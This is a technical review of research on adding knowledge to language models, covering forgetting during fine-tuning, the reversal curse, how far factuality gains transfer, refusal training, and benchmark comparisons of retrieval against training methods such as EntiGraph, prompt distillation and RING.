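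Known facts can slow the learning of new ones, however. Pletenev and colleagues found that adding known facts gave the best balance between facts gained and lost. But with ten known facts for each of 3,000 new ones, the model learned only 48% of the new facts in ten passes, compared with 98% without the known facts.

Dang and colleagues also found that the harm spreads more through similar wording than through similar meaning. In one of their tasks, the model must say whether a person's birth year is odd. Across such tasks, training on unknown people lowered performance by 17% on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, such as whether the year is even, and by 7% on questions with the same meaning but quite different wording. This is compatible with interference, since questions with similar wording probably produce similar keys.

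Using a larger model did not prevent the loss of accuracy. When one type of fact was entirely unknown, an 8-billion-parameter model lost 81% of its accuracy on that type after one pass through the training data, and a 32-billion-parameter model lost 74%.

Continued pretraining, which Becker and colleagues prefer for adding knowledge, did not remove the risk either. In a short run on birth years the model did not know, its accuracy on those it did know was 56%, compared with 66% when the run used known facts. With smaller batches, which meant many more updates to the weights, accuracy was 2% with unknown facts and 42% with known ones. The training text was a string of questions and answers, so documents that describe each fact in several ways may do less damage.

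### Where the damage happens

Dang and colleagues trace the errors to attention. As a model learned unknown facts, it gave less weight to the person's name and more to the surrounding words. This drop in attention to the name correlated with the drop in accuracy. Adding a penalty that kept the attention layers' outputs close to their earlier values reduced forgetting.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, reached a different conclusion. They trained a very small model, with 44 million parameters, on biographies of 64,000 invented people and then fine-tuned it on new people. Recall of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new ones. Attention barely changed, and a tiny network with no attention layers showed the same collapse, so the researchers attribute it to the feed-forward layers.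 Including old biographies in the fine-tuning data reduced the final loss but did not prevent the early drop.

The two findings may be compatible. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, training only the feed-forward layers caused the full loss. But changing those layers also changes the input to later attention layers, so attention to a name can weaken even if the attention weights stay fixed. The findings could also differ because Zucchet and colleagues used a far smaller model, trained only on biographies.

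Zucchet and colleagues use "hallucination" differently, to mean a confident wrong prediction about a person the model has never encountered. Their model began to make such predictions as soon as it started learning facts about individuals, well before any fine-tuning. They also found that fine-tuning was fairly safe when it covered people a model had seen only rarely in pretraining. There was no sudden collapse, and accuracy on those people rose from about 50% to nearly 70%. Calderon and colleagues found that large models store many facts they can't recall. If Zucchet and colleagues' result holds for large models, training them to recall those facts may carry much less risk than teaching them new ones.

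Some of the forgotten facts may also still be in the weights. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found that recall of old facts in a small model could collapse, partly recover as training on new facts continued, and then slowly decline. The collapse happened when the new answers all came from one part of the vocabulary. In that case, training shifted the model's internal states in the same direction for every subject, old or new, which made the new kind of answer more likely for all of them. Subtracting this shift removed the collapse but not the slow decline.

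The researchers then taught OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model, the manufacturers of real products. Its recall of old facts fell and did not recover with more training. The change that training makes to each table of weights combines many simple patterns, and removing the largest pattern from every table restored most of the old facts. Removing a random pattern of the same size had no effect. The edited model also lost some of the new facts, but at the same accuracy on new facts, it recalled more old ones than the unedited model. A fact that the model can't recall is of no use to a user, but it should be easier to restore than one that training has erased.

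### What this means for knowledge injection

These experiments make a strong case against fine-tuning a model on a list of unfamiliar facts until it has learned them all. They don't show that learning must cause forgetting, because self-distillation taught nearly the same facts with much less of it. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports another promising remedy, adjusting the size of the updates according to the loss, which reduced forgetting without reducing new learning. Making every update smaller also reduced forgetting, but the model learned less. Becker and colleagues treat protection against forgetting as separate from their method of filtering the training answers, so a developer could use both.

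Losing even a small percentage of known facts can outweigh the gains from training if a model knows a lot. In Kaplan and colleagues' main experiment, ordinary fine-tuning taught about 7,600 new facts and lost around 15% of the well-known facts of the same types. If that rate applied to all such facts, a model that knew more than about 50,000 of them would lose more facts than it learned. With self-distillation, the break-even point would be about 370,000. These estimates count every fact equally, but users probably ask about well-known facts more often than obscure ones, which makes the losses more harmful.

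Protecting facts also doesn't necessarily protect a model's other abilities. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned three small assistants on 9,600 short questions and answers about new facts. The accuracy of one of them, SmolLM3-3B, rose 21 points on the biomedical test questions, but its score on following instructions fell from 71% to 9%. It had learned to keep every answer as short as the training answers, and wrote only one sentence when asked for a letter to a friend.

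Shi and colleagues tested a penalty similar to Kaplan and colleagues', which kept the model close to its original predictions on the new answers. It helped only a little, reducing the average fall across five general tests from 28.1 points to 20.6. When they instead applied the penalty to the model's own earlier replies to general instructions, the fall was only 2.4 points, and the model learned as many new facts. The comparison with Kaplan and colleagues' method isn't exact, because Shi and colleagues' penalty on the new answers was weaker and used a teacher that hadn't yet learned the question format. But the results suggest that developers need to protect each kind of behaviour they want to keep.

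The measured harm also depends on the test. Across the three models, ordinary fine-tuning lowered scores by 35 points on tests that required a written answer but by only 0.4 points on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed most of the harm.

Most studies that report success with knowledge injection have not measured how many correct answers the model lost. Ferdinan and colleagues checked for forgetting but did not count lost facts. Yeo and colleagues came closer by testing questions that the models could already answer, but they reported which answers GPT-4 preferred, not how many had become wrong. Both teams used preference training, which Gekhman and colleagues left for future work, so it is unclear how many correct answers the two teams' models lost.

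ResMem leaves the model's original weights unchanged, but Han and colleagues found that it lost more than one correct answer for every two it gained.

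## Whether the improvement carries over to related questions and domains

Some supporters of training on missing knowledge expect it to reduce hallucination about facts outside the training data too. If they are right, a developer could train a model on a sample of the facts it lacks and also reduce its errors in related fields. That would be valuable because nobody can list every fact users will ask about.

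An improvement can carry over in four ways. Suppose a developer trains a model on the fact that Fiona Apple won a Grammy in 2021 for "Shameika". The model might then do better on:

- the same fact in other words ("Name the song that earned Fiona Apple a 2021 Grammy")
- a fact that follows from it, by reversing it or combining it with another fact ("Who sang 'Shameika'?")
- other facts on the same topic, such as who won the award a year earlier
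- other domains, such as the side effects of a drug.

Storing a new fact can explain improvement only on questions that the fact helps answer. Learning that "Shameika" won an award doesn't tell a model who won the time before, or what a drug's side effects are. If the model gets better at those questions too, its behaviour must have changed. It may decline more often, make fewer claims, or make better use of what it learned in pretraining.

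Facts that follow a pattern are a partial exception. A model that has learned where a hundred villages are may guess the location of another from its name. But such guesses can be wrong, as when Kaplan and colleagues' models confused real places with invented ones that had similar names.

The cause of the improvement matters in practice because a change in the model's behaviour can prevent false statements without supplying any missing facts, and a developer may be able to make that change without looking for gaps in the model's knowledge.

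### The same fact in other words

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The training data stated each fact in ten differently worded sentences and contained no questions. The researchers then asked the models to name the cure, confirm the right one and reject a wrong one.

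Most of the models eventually managed all three, so facts do carry over to new wordings. But the models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it. At some points in training, a model judged answers well above chance while almost never stating the fact. The training loss fell steadily throughout and did not reflect this gap. Tests that supply the possible answers, such as Padmanabhan and colleagues' multiple-choice test of DiSC, may therefore overstate how much a model can say unprompted.

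Davidson and colleagues also changed the answers in the training sentences and continued training. The models began to give the new answers but still confirmed the old ones when the researchers suggested them, probably because no training sentence said that the old answers were wrong. Real updates have the same problem, since an article about a new president rarely says that earlier articles are out of date.

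### Facts that follow from the training text

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that language models often can't reverse facts from their training the way people can. Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space, for example, can also say who the first woman in space was. Berglund, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of invented people, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model named the right person 96.7% of the time when given the description, but produced the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name.

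The failure also occurred in the other direction. After training on sentences that began with the name, the model was given the description, and it assigned the correct name no more probability than a random one. Using a larger model, training on 30 wordings of each fact, or training on other facts in both orders did not help.

The same pattern appeared with real people. GPT-4 could name a parent for 79% of celebrities, including Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When Berglund and colleagues gave it the parents it had named and asked for the child, it answered correctly only 33% of the time.

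Part of the cause is that most language models learn only to predict what comes next. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) tested GLM, a model that learned to fill in gaps in text, and reported about 80% accuracy on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained an ordinary model on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved its answers to reversed questions.

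The reversal curse does not apply to text in the model's input. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same facts either as training data or in its input. On reversed questions about Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, the model was almost always right when the facts were in its input. After fine-tuning, it was almost always wrong, even though picking at random from the four names offered would have scored 25%. It had learned to favour the names it was trained to produce, whatever the question.

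Their second test used more closely connected facts. They took 110 real categories of animals and objects and replaced the words with nonsense, so that "dogs are mammals" became "gruds are abmes". Some questions reversed a fact, and others combined two, such as concluding that gruds are rony from the facts that gruds are abmes and abmes are rony. Fine-tuning did better than chance on reversals, probably because related facts also pointed to the answer, but reading still did better on both kinds of question. Neither method did well on categories that the documents described with only one fact.

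Lampinen and colleagues narrowed the gap by using a model to generate rewordings, reversals and conclusions from the documents, then adding these to the training data. In many tests, the fine-tuned model did better than a model given the original text in its prompt. So training can cover derived facts if the developer generates them in advance, though the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of documents.

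Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, found the same weakness in a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They fine-tuned it on two separate sets of invented facts, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason about the first set before answering, by recalling and combining relevant facts. On some questions that required two facts, it did about as well as a model that could read all the facts.

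The reasoning also worked on the second set of facts, which the model had learned but never practised reasoning about. However, writing out conclusions from the first set gave no measurable benefit on the second. The model had therefore learned both the facts and a general skill for using facts in its weights, though the skill works only when the facts are already there.

The model still struggled with pure reversals, where it had to name a person from a description. To identify a free-diver who had swum with the Kraken, it named fictional celebrities one by one and checked whether each one's description matched. This approach fails if the model never comes up with the right name or misremembers the description. It worked better than ordinary fine-tuning, which failed even with 16 attempts, but much worse than giving the model the text to read.

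These experiments test reading under favorable conditions, because the researchers put all the facts, or a large sample of them, in the model's input. A retrieval system has to find the right passage first. The same passage can answer a question and its reverse, but a question that combines facts may require two passages and may not mention the subject of the second.

### Other facts on the same topic

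Yeo and colleagues' test questions covered the same ten topics as their training data but came from other articles, so a model trained on some musicians was tested on others. Its answers still improved far more often than they got worse. A few of the facts may have appeared in both sets of articles, but memorizing the training answers can't explain most of this gain.

The model may have improved by learning to leave out details it is uncertain about. In one training pair, the preferred answer stopped after naming "Shameika", while the rejected one added that the song had a catchy melody and was one of the singer's most popular tracks. Training on thousands of such pairs could make a model's answers shorter, and GPT-4, which judged the answers by their truthfulness, would then prefer them even if the model had learned no new facts.

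The model may also have become better at recalling Wikipedia articles from its pretraining. Yeo and colleagues didn't report how many claims the answers contained or how often the models declined to answer, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations. They also tested DoLa, which tries to draw out a model's existing knowledge by changing how it chooses each word, without further training. It brought only marginal gains in the two larger models. This is weak evidence against the recall explanation, since a different method might have worked.

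The same models showed little improvement outside the ten topics. After preference training, all three had the same MMLU score as before, to one decimal place. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the smallest model gained 0.9 points while the others lost 1.2 and 0.3. The study is good evidence of improvement on untrained facts about familiar topics, but not in other domains.

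### Training on people who don't exist

Liu, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, made a model more accurate about real people by training it only on invented ones. Their method, Prereq-Tune, separates learning facts from learning how to answer, using two LoRA adapters:

1. The first adapter learns facts about invented people from many reworded statements. The researchers then freeze it.
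2. With the first adapter attached, the second learns to write biographies of the same people. The combined model already knows every fact in these biographies, so it has no reason to learn to guess.
3. The researchers remove the first adapter, along with the invented facts, and keep the second.

They also made five versions of the first adapter, with different facts about each person. One version might contain only Avery Linwood's birth year and another only the birthplace. The second adapter had to produce a biography that matched whichever version was attached. This trained it to report what the model knew and leave out the rest.

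The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on 183 real people.

| Fine-tuning | Claims correct | Claims per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, real people | 32.7% | 20.8 |
| Ordinary, only well-known real people | 41.2% | 15.4 |
| Ordinary, invented people | 15.4% | 20.6 |
| Prereq-Tune, invented people | 45.3% | 16.0 |
| Prereq-Tune, invented medical topics | 44.1% | 14.9 |

Most of Prereq-Tune's improvement over ordinary training on real people came from leaving out false claims. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 7.2 correct claims per biography, up from 6.8, and 8.8 wrong ones, down from 14.0.

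The gain can't have come from new facts about real people, because the training data contained none. The model also didn't retain the invented facts. In a separate test with short questions, the second adapter alone answered 4.0% of questions about the invented training facts correctly, the same as a model that had never trained on them. Ordinary fine-tuning on those facts raised accuracy to 58.0%.

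The new behaviour also carried over to another domain. The model that learned from invented medical topics did nearly as well on biographies as the one that learned from invented people. A model trained on invented people got 74.8% of its medical claims right, compared with 69.9% for a model given ordinary fine-tuning on real medical topics.

The effect was much smaller on short questions. Accuracy on PopQA rose only from 46.4% to 47.9%, even though Liu and colleagues included real questions in the training data. A model writing a biography can choose which facts to include, but a question about a film's director has one right answer, and the model can't substitute another fact if it doesn't know it. Changing a model's behaviour therefore seems to help most when the model can choose what to say.

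### From one domain to another

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested whether improvements carry over between biographies, plots of books and films, and explanations of medical terms. The researchers had three open models write about each subject, split the text into individual claims and removed those that seemed false. They then trained each model on the remaining claims.

The researchers compared two filters. One checked each claim against a Wikipedia article. The other was a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal state whether a claim is true. The researchers regard the probe's output as what the model believes. They trained it on claims about other subjects that a program had checked against documents, so this method still needed some documents.

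The probe let through more false claims than the document check, yet training on the claims it accepted gave better results. For Mistral 7B on biographies, the share of supported claims was 76.6% with the probe and 69.5% with the document check. Training on text from the Wikipedia articles gave 54.9%. The probe beat the document check in all nine combinations of model and subject, though by only 0.1 points in one. This fits Becker and colleagues' argument that training on unfamiliar facts teaches models to guess, even when the facts are true. But the claims that only the probe accepted were shorter and less detailed, so part of the gain may come from vaguer writing.

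The table shows the share of Mistral's claims that had support after training with the probe.

| Trained on | Tested on biographies | Tested on plots | Tested on medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.6% | 13.6% | 34.6% |
| Biographies | 76.6% | 59.7% | 53.6% |
| Plots | 68.6% | 70.9% | 52.0% |
| Medical terms | 56.8% | 54.1% | 68.8% |

Every kind of training helped with every subject, though training on the subject of the test helped most. A model can't learn medicine from film plots, so the improvement in medicine after such training must come from a change in its behaviour. Mistral's answers became shorter. Before training, it made about 66 claims per medical term, of which about 23 had support. After training on biographies, it made about 24, of which about 13 had support. It therefore made around 32 fewer unsupported claims, but also 10 fewer supported ones.

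Shorter answers account for a large part of the gain. When the researchers removed claims at random, rather than based on whether they were true, Mistral's score on biographies still rose from 29.6% to 53.4%. Refusals also contributed to some results. For example, the model trained on plots declined to write 44.5% of the biographies.

Transfer was weaker in Llama 2 7B. After training on medical terms, its score on plots fell from 47.4% to 46.4%, or to 38.2% with the document check. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* also acknowledges that the method depends on the model already having relevant knowledge. If the model knew nothing about a domain, the training could at most make it abstain.

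Harm from training on unknown facts can also spread to other questions. Gong, Huang and Liang (2025), in *From Parameters to Prompts*, fine-tuned copies of four models on either known or unknown facts from EntityQuestions, then tested both copies of each model on increasingly different questions. They measured question similarity with embeddings, on a scale where 1 means identical. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B at the end of training.

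| Test questions | Similarity | Trained on known facts | Trained on unknown facts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same set as training | – | 38.5% | 24.8% | 13.7 |
| Other EntityQuestions | 0.86 | 36.6% | 28.9% | 7.7 |
| PopQA | 0.82 | 32.1% | 23.8% | 8.3 |
| MMLU | 0.55 | 67.1% | 66.7% | 0.4 |

The choice of training facts mattered a lot for similar questions but hardly mattered for MMLU. Gong and colleagues explain this by treating a model's knowledge as a network in which similar people and places are connected. Learning a fact about one can change the model's answers about its neighbours, but not about distant subjects. Their proof assumes a much simpler model than the ones they tested. The small gap on MMLU may also reflect its multiple-choice format, since Shi and colleagues found that most of the damage visible in written answers did not show up in MMLU scores.

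Worked examples in the prompt removed most of the gap. With them, an earlier checkpoint of the model fine-tuned on unknown facts rose from 28.3% to 41.6% on EntityQuestions, close to the 43.5% of the model fine-tuned on known facts. The examples involved no further training, so the checkpoint must still have held many of the facts it had failed to state. Fine-tuning had mainly changed how it responded to questions asked without examples.

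### Whether caution carries over

If much of the transfer comes from caution, a developer could teach caution directly. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) describe refusal as a "meta-skill" that a model can learn on some tasks and apply to others. They had a model answer a set of training questions, then added "I am sure" to each question's correct answer if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. In another version, they replaced the correct answers to the questions it had got wrong with refusals.

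One study trained models on 15 subject areas of ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, and tested them on the other 16. The results are clearest for the version in which the model could refuse to answer. After this training, LLaMA 13B answered 30% of the questions from the new areas and got 76% of those right. The untrained model got 34% of all the questions right but 69% of the ones the trained model answered, so the trained model was selecting questions it had a good chance of getting right.

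The model was also too cautious. By these figures, it declined about 40% of the questions that the untrained model could answer. It got 23% of all the questions right and 7% wrong, compared with 42% right and 58% wrong for ordinary fine-tuning. If a right answer earns one point, the cautious model scores higher when a wrong answer loses more than about 0.37 points. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, did worse. It answered 41% of the questions from new areas and got only 44% of those right.

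The version that says "I am sure" or "I am unsure" also had mixed results on the new areas. Zhang and colleagues used a score that is high when a model is most confident in its correct answers. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 77.3, compared with 64.1 after ordinary fine-tuning. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.6, compared with 78.1 after ordinary fine-tuning.

The models refused more than 85% of questions with no answer, such as how long an imaginary animal called a Leogoteo lives. Ordinary fine-tuned models refused at most 35%, even though the prompt allowed them to refuse. But an invented animal is probably easier to detect than a gap in real knowledge, as Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel's results suggest. The evidence supports some transfer of caution, especially in larger models, but developers would still need to test for it in each new domain.

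### Adding a new domain with retrieval

An index of papers on heart disease won't help a model answer questions about kidney disease, but an organisation can extend retrieval to the new domain by adding the missing papers, much as customers could add their own steps to Béchard and Marquez Ayala's workflow tool. The search still has to work in the new field, and an encoder trained on general web questions may rank specialist passages badly.

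### An experiment that could settle the question

To find out whether filling gaps in one domain helps in another, a researcher could train a model on what it doesn't know about heart disease and test it on kidney disease. Before training, the researcher would ask each kidney question several times to find out which ones the model can answer. Questions whose answers appear in the heart documents would have to go, since some drugs and symptoms are common to both. After training, the researcher would measure three things separately:

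- Stored facts: how many of the kidney questions that the model could answer before does it still get right?
- Untrained facts: when it has to answer, how many of the other kidney questions does it now get right?
- Abstention: when it may decline, how often does it do so in each group?

If the model makes fewer errors only because it declines more questions, the training has taught it caution. More correct answers in the second group would be more interesting, but they could still come from better recall of facts the model already knew. The researcher could check this with Calderon and colleagues' method, by testing before training whether the model can complete the original passage about each fact. If the gains are limited to facts whose passages it could complete, the training has improved recall. Gains on the remaining facts, beyond what guessing would produce, would be the best evidence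 that learning about hearts had taught the model something about kidneys.

The experiment also needs a control, a second copy of the model trained the same way but on invented diseases, with the same number of facts and the same style of answer. If both copies improve equally on kidney disease, the real heart facts contributed nothing to the transfer, and the developer could have skipped the search for gaps in the model's knowledge. Liu and colleagues' results make this outcome plausible for long answers, at least with a method that prevents training on invented facts from making the model more likely to guess.

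## Retrieval and training compared on the same documents

Most of the experiments described so far tested either retrieval or training, but not both. A direct comparison gives both methods the same documents, starting model and questions. One copy of the model trains on the documents and answers closed-book, while another gets no further training and searches the documents for each question. Researchers have run several such comparisons and reached opposite conclusions, largely because they differed in how much effort they put into each method.

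### The early comparisons

Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, compared the two methods on three open 7-billion-parameter models. They collected Wikipedia text about events in the United States between August and November 2023, after the models' training data ended, and used GPT-4 to write 910 multiple-choice questions about it. To test training, they continued pretraining the models on either the original text or a version with ten paraphrases of each passage. To test retrieval, they used an embedding search to supply up to five passages.

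| | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Orca 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 48.1% | 35.3% | 45.6% |
| Trained on the original text | 50.4% | 21.9% | 51.1% |
| Trained with paraphrases | 58.8% | 39.2% | 56.6% |
| Retrieval | 87.5% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| Trained with paraphrases, plus retrieval | 83.0% | 52.0% | 82.6% |

Training on the original text helped two models slightly and made Llama 2 much worse. Training on paraphrases helped all three, but retrieval still helped much more. In the last row, the trained models made poorer use of retrieved text than the untrained ones, so combining the methods can work less well than retrieval alone.

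Ovadia and colleagues also tested five MMLU subjects, such as anatomy and prehistory, which the models had probably read about in pretraining. Retrieval beat training on the original text in 28 of 30 comparisons, though never by more than about 11 points.

*Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues, 2026) summarises two comparisons of retrieval and fine-tuning from 2024. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi grouped Wikipedia articles by popularity and found that retrieval improved accuracy much more than fine-tuning did, especially for less popular articles. Balaguer and colleagues compared the two methods on agricultural data and got the best results from combining them.

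These results strongly favored retrieval. But Ovadia and colleagues had already shown with their paraphrases that the result depends on the training text, and using more than ten rewordings might have changed it further.

### EntiGraph: generating text about connections

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, generated far more text, and more varied text, from a small collection. Their method, EntiGraph, has two steps:

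1. A language model reads a document and lists its important entities, such as people, places and concepts.
2. For each pair and each group of three, the model gets the document again and writes about how those entities are related in it.

A document with 30 entities has 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, so writing about each combination can turn even a short article into a lot of text. Each piece presents the same facts in a different way. Keeping the document in the prompt makes the model less likely to invent facts.

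The researchers started with 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens, and used GPT-4 Turbo to generate 455 million tokens from them, about 350 times as much text. They trained Llama 3 8B on the generated text for two passes, with some general web text mixed in. They then tested it on 4,609 four-option questions, adding the article's title and author to each so that the question made sense without the article.

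| Llama 3 8B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No documents | 39.5% |
| EntiGraph training | 56.2% |
| Retrieval | 60.4% |
| EntiGraph training and retrieval | 62.6% |

Retrieval added 20.9 points and training with EntiGraph added 16.7, or 80% as much. Combining them added 2.3 points over retrieval alone. Training on the original articles left the model worse than it started. As the amount of text grew, results improved much more slowly with simple rephrasing than with EntiGraph, and the researchers stopped rephrasing at 38 million tokens.

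The 80% figure depends on how well the model uses the retrieved text. The search found the right article for 99.6% of questions, although not necessarily the right part of it, but Llama answered only 60% correctly. GPT-4 scored 86% with the whole article in its input. Retrieval would probably have been a much stronger baseline with a model that used the text better.

EntiGraph also reduced false claims in longer answers. The researchers further trained the models to follow instructions, then asked them to summarise articles from memory. When asked for more detail, the model trained on the original articles added false claims but few important points, while the model trained on EntiGraph data added important points with only a small increase in false claims.

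It may seem odd that rewriting helps, since it adds no facts. The researchers explain it with a simple model of memory. Suppose one sentence connects A with B, and another connects B with C. A model that memorises only the connections it reads won't learn how A relates to C. The generating model has the whole document in front of it, so it can write that connection out. In the simplified version, each step picks two entities at random. If a chain of stated connections joins them, the step adds a direct connection from the first entity to every other one in the chain. After t steps, the share of all possible connections that the model knows is roughly

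p + C × (1 − Σ μ(k) × (1 − a(k))^t)

Here p is the share stated in the documents, and C sets how much more the chains can eventually supply. The connections fall into groups. Group k makes up a share μ(k) of the total, and each step has a chance a(k) of adding any given connection from that group. If that chance is 1%, a connection has a 63% chance of being added within 100 steps and a 99% chance within 500. If it is 0.1%, the figures are 10% and 39%. Easy connections are therefore added early, and progress then slows. The measured accuracy followed this pattern, with each doubling of the text adding about the same number of points over much of the range. The formula also has a ceiling, because rewriting can't add a connection that the documents don't imply.

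A 350-fold expansion is practical for 265 articles but would be very expensive for a collection the size of Wikipedia. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a thesis that includes the EntiGraph work, still describes learning from small collections after pretraining as highly data-inefficient.

### Prompt distillation and the choice of opponent

*Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues, 2024) came closer to matching retrieval by using context distillation, which the researchers call prompt distillation. The model writes practice questions and answers about each document, and the student is a copy of the model with a LoRA adapter. The researchers sampled the answers with a lot of randomness, so some contain mistakes. These do little harm because the student learns the teacher's predictions for each next word instead of copying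 the answers. The teacher has the document, and its predictions include how to recover after a mistake.

The comparison used four collections of about 200 documents each: Amazon reviews, Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles and Reddit posts. Each collection had 1,000 test questions adapted from an existing dataset. The model had no access to that dataset when it wrote its practice questions. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B, averaged over the four collections.

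| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No documents | 35.6% |
| Training on the original text | 46.5% |
| Fine-tuning on generated answers | 80.7% |
| Retrieval by keyword search | 85.2% |
| Prompt distillation | 88.4% |
| Retrieval by embedding search | 89.2% |
| Prompt distillation and embedding search | 90.0% |
| Larger version of prompt distillation | 90.5% |
| Correct document always supplied | 93.9% |

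Whether training or retrieval comes out ahead in this table depends on which rows are compared. Training on the original text scores 39 points below keyword search. Prompt distillation scores 3 points above keyword search and slightly below embedding search, while the larger version scores slightly above embedding search. None of the trained models matches a search that never fails.

Prompt distillation needed a very large number of practice questions and a large adapter to do this well. The standard version used 30 practice questions for every test question, or about 150 per document, and the larger version used 200, or about 1,000 per document. On the New York Times articles, accuracy was 83.0% with 5 practice questions per test question, 93.7% with 30 and 96.5% with 100, compared with 96.3% for embedding search. Most runs used an adapter rank of 1,024, and accuracy fell steadily at lower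 ranks.

Prompt distillation required a model capable enough to write good practice material. With Qwen2.5-3B, it averaged 79.2%, and embedding search averaged 86.8%. Using answers from a 14-billion-parameter model raised the distillation average to 81.5%, still well below embedding search.

Prompt distillation also helped when search was difficult. Many Reddit posts ask for advice in similar words, so the search often returned the wrong ones. Prompt distillation scored 79.5% on these posts, compared with 78.6% for embedding search and 69.2% for keyword search.

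Retrieval still clearly outperformed training when a question needed facts from two paragraphs. The researchers tested this with 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, using the ten paragraphs that come with each question.

| HotpotQA | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 53.0% | 43.5% | 28.8% |
| Prompt distillation | 73.7% | 73.4% | 59.1% |
| Retrieval | 79.5% | 83.5% | 73.5% |
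| Both | 82.1% | 87.0% | 76.9% |

Each practice question covered a single paragraph, so the questions did not train the models to combine facts. Kujanpää and colleagues suggest trying questions written from several paragraphs, which might narrow the gap.

None of these comparisons includes questions about a whole collection of documents, such as which complaint is most common in a company's records. A model given ten retrieved passages can't answer such questions reliably, but it isn't clear that a model trained on the documents could either.

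Prompt distillation also caused some forgetting. Llama's average on six subjects of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 38.3% to 34.0%. The larger version scored 37.9%, partly because half of its training examples were general instructions on which the student was trained to match the original model.

### Practising on the same facts as the test

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* that fine-tuning beat retrieval by a wide margin. They wrote more than 10,000 multiple-choice questions about events of 2024, and each question requires combining several facts. The table shows accuracy for three older models.

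| | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 27.6% | 27.8% | 32.6% |
| Continued pretraining on the articles | 32.0% | 32.9% | 39.2% |
| Retrieval with reranking | 65.4% | 67.2% | 75.3% |
| Fine-tuning on questions | 81.3% | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The fine-tuned models had a big advantage. DeepSeek-R1 wrote their training questions from the same short passages that GPT-4 used to write the test questions, so many test questions probably resembled the training ones. Fine-tuning also gave each model a classification head, an extra layer that only chooses between the options. That layer may have learned patterns in how the questions were written, such as the correct option being more detailed. The retrieval models had only three worked examples in the prompt. The researchers note that this kind of fine-tuning can mix learning facts with learning the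 test format.

A fairer experiment would also train the retrieval model on the question format and include test questions about events that neither model had practised on. If the fine-tuned model also did well on those questions, it would have mainly learned how to take the test, rather than facts about the events.

The answers were also easier to find by search than those in HotpotQA. Each question came from a passage of about 200 tokens, so a single search result could contain every fact needed to answer it.

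### RING: training a model to search its own weights

Context distillation copies how a model uses a passage, but not the search that finds the passage. In *RING*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2026) try to train the search as well. They copy the model's feed-forward layers, which probably store many of its facts, and train part of the copy on new documents. At each token, a small network called a router chooses between the original layers and the copy.

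The model then learns to write out a relevant passage of about 200 tokens from memory and use it to answer the question. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for correct answers and for passages that closely match the real text. The researchers compared exact wording because a looser comparison could reward passages that sounded right but were false.

Tests of RING used about 170,000 Chinese news articles from June and July 2025, along with English translations. The models were Qwen3 8B and 14B, which predate the articles.

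| | 8B, English | 8B, Chinese | 14B, English | 14B, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 6.8% | 7.2% | 7.3% | 7.7% |
| Ordinary training of all weights | 26.9% | 27.1% | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| Best search, one result | 33.8% | 35.3% | 31.8% | 33.3% |
| Search with reranking, three results | 39.5% | 41.1% | 38.3% | 39.8% |
| RING | 35.1% | 32.4% | 41.2% | 37.9% |

In three of the four columns, RING beats a search that supplies one result, but it beats the stronger search in only one. That win may overstate RING's advantage, because the 14-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the smaller one with the same search system, which suggests that the retrieval setup didn't suit it. RING's lead over the best English retrieval result from either model is only 1.7 points.

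RING was also trained with reinforcement learning on news questions, while the retrieval models were not. Before this training, the smaller version of RING scored 28.4% in English, less than the same model with a single search result. Reinforcement learning added almost 7 points, and similar training might have helped a model that reads retrieved text.

RING has a clearer advantage in speed. The smaller RING model began its English responses after 0.40 seconds, compared with 4.05 seconds for the strongest retrieval system. But its responses begin with the recalled passage, so users probably wait longer than 0.40 seconds for the answer itself.

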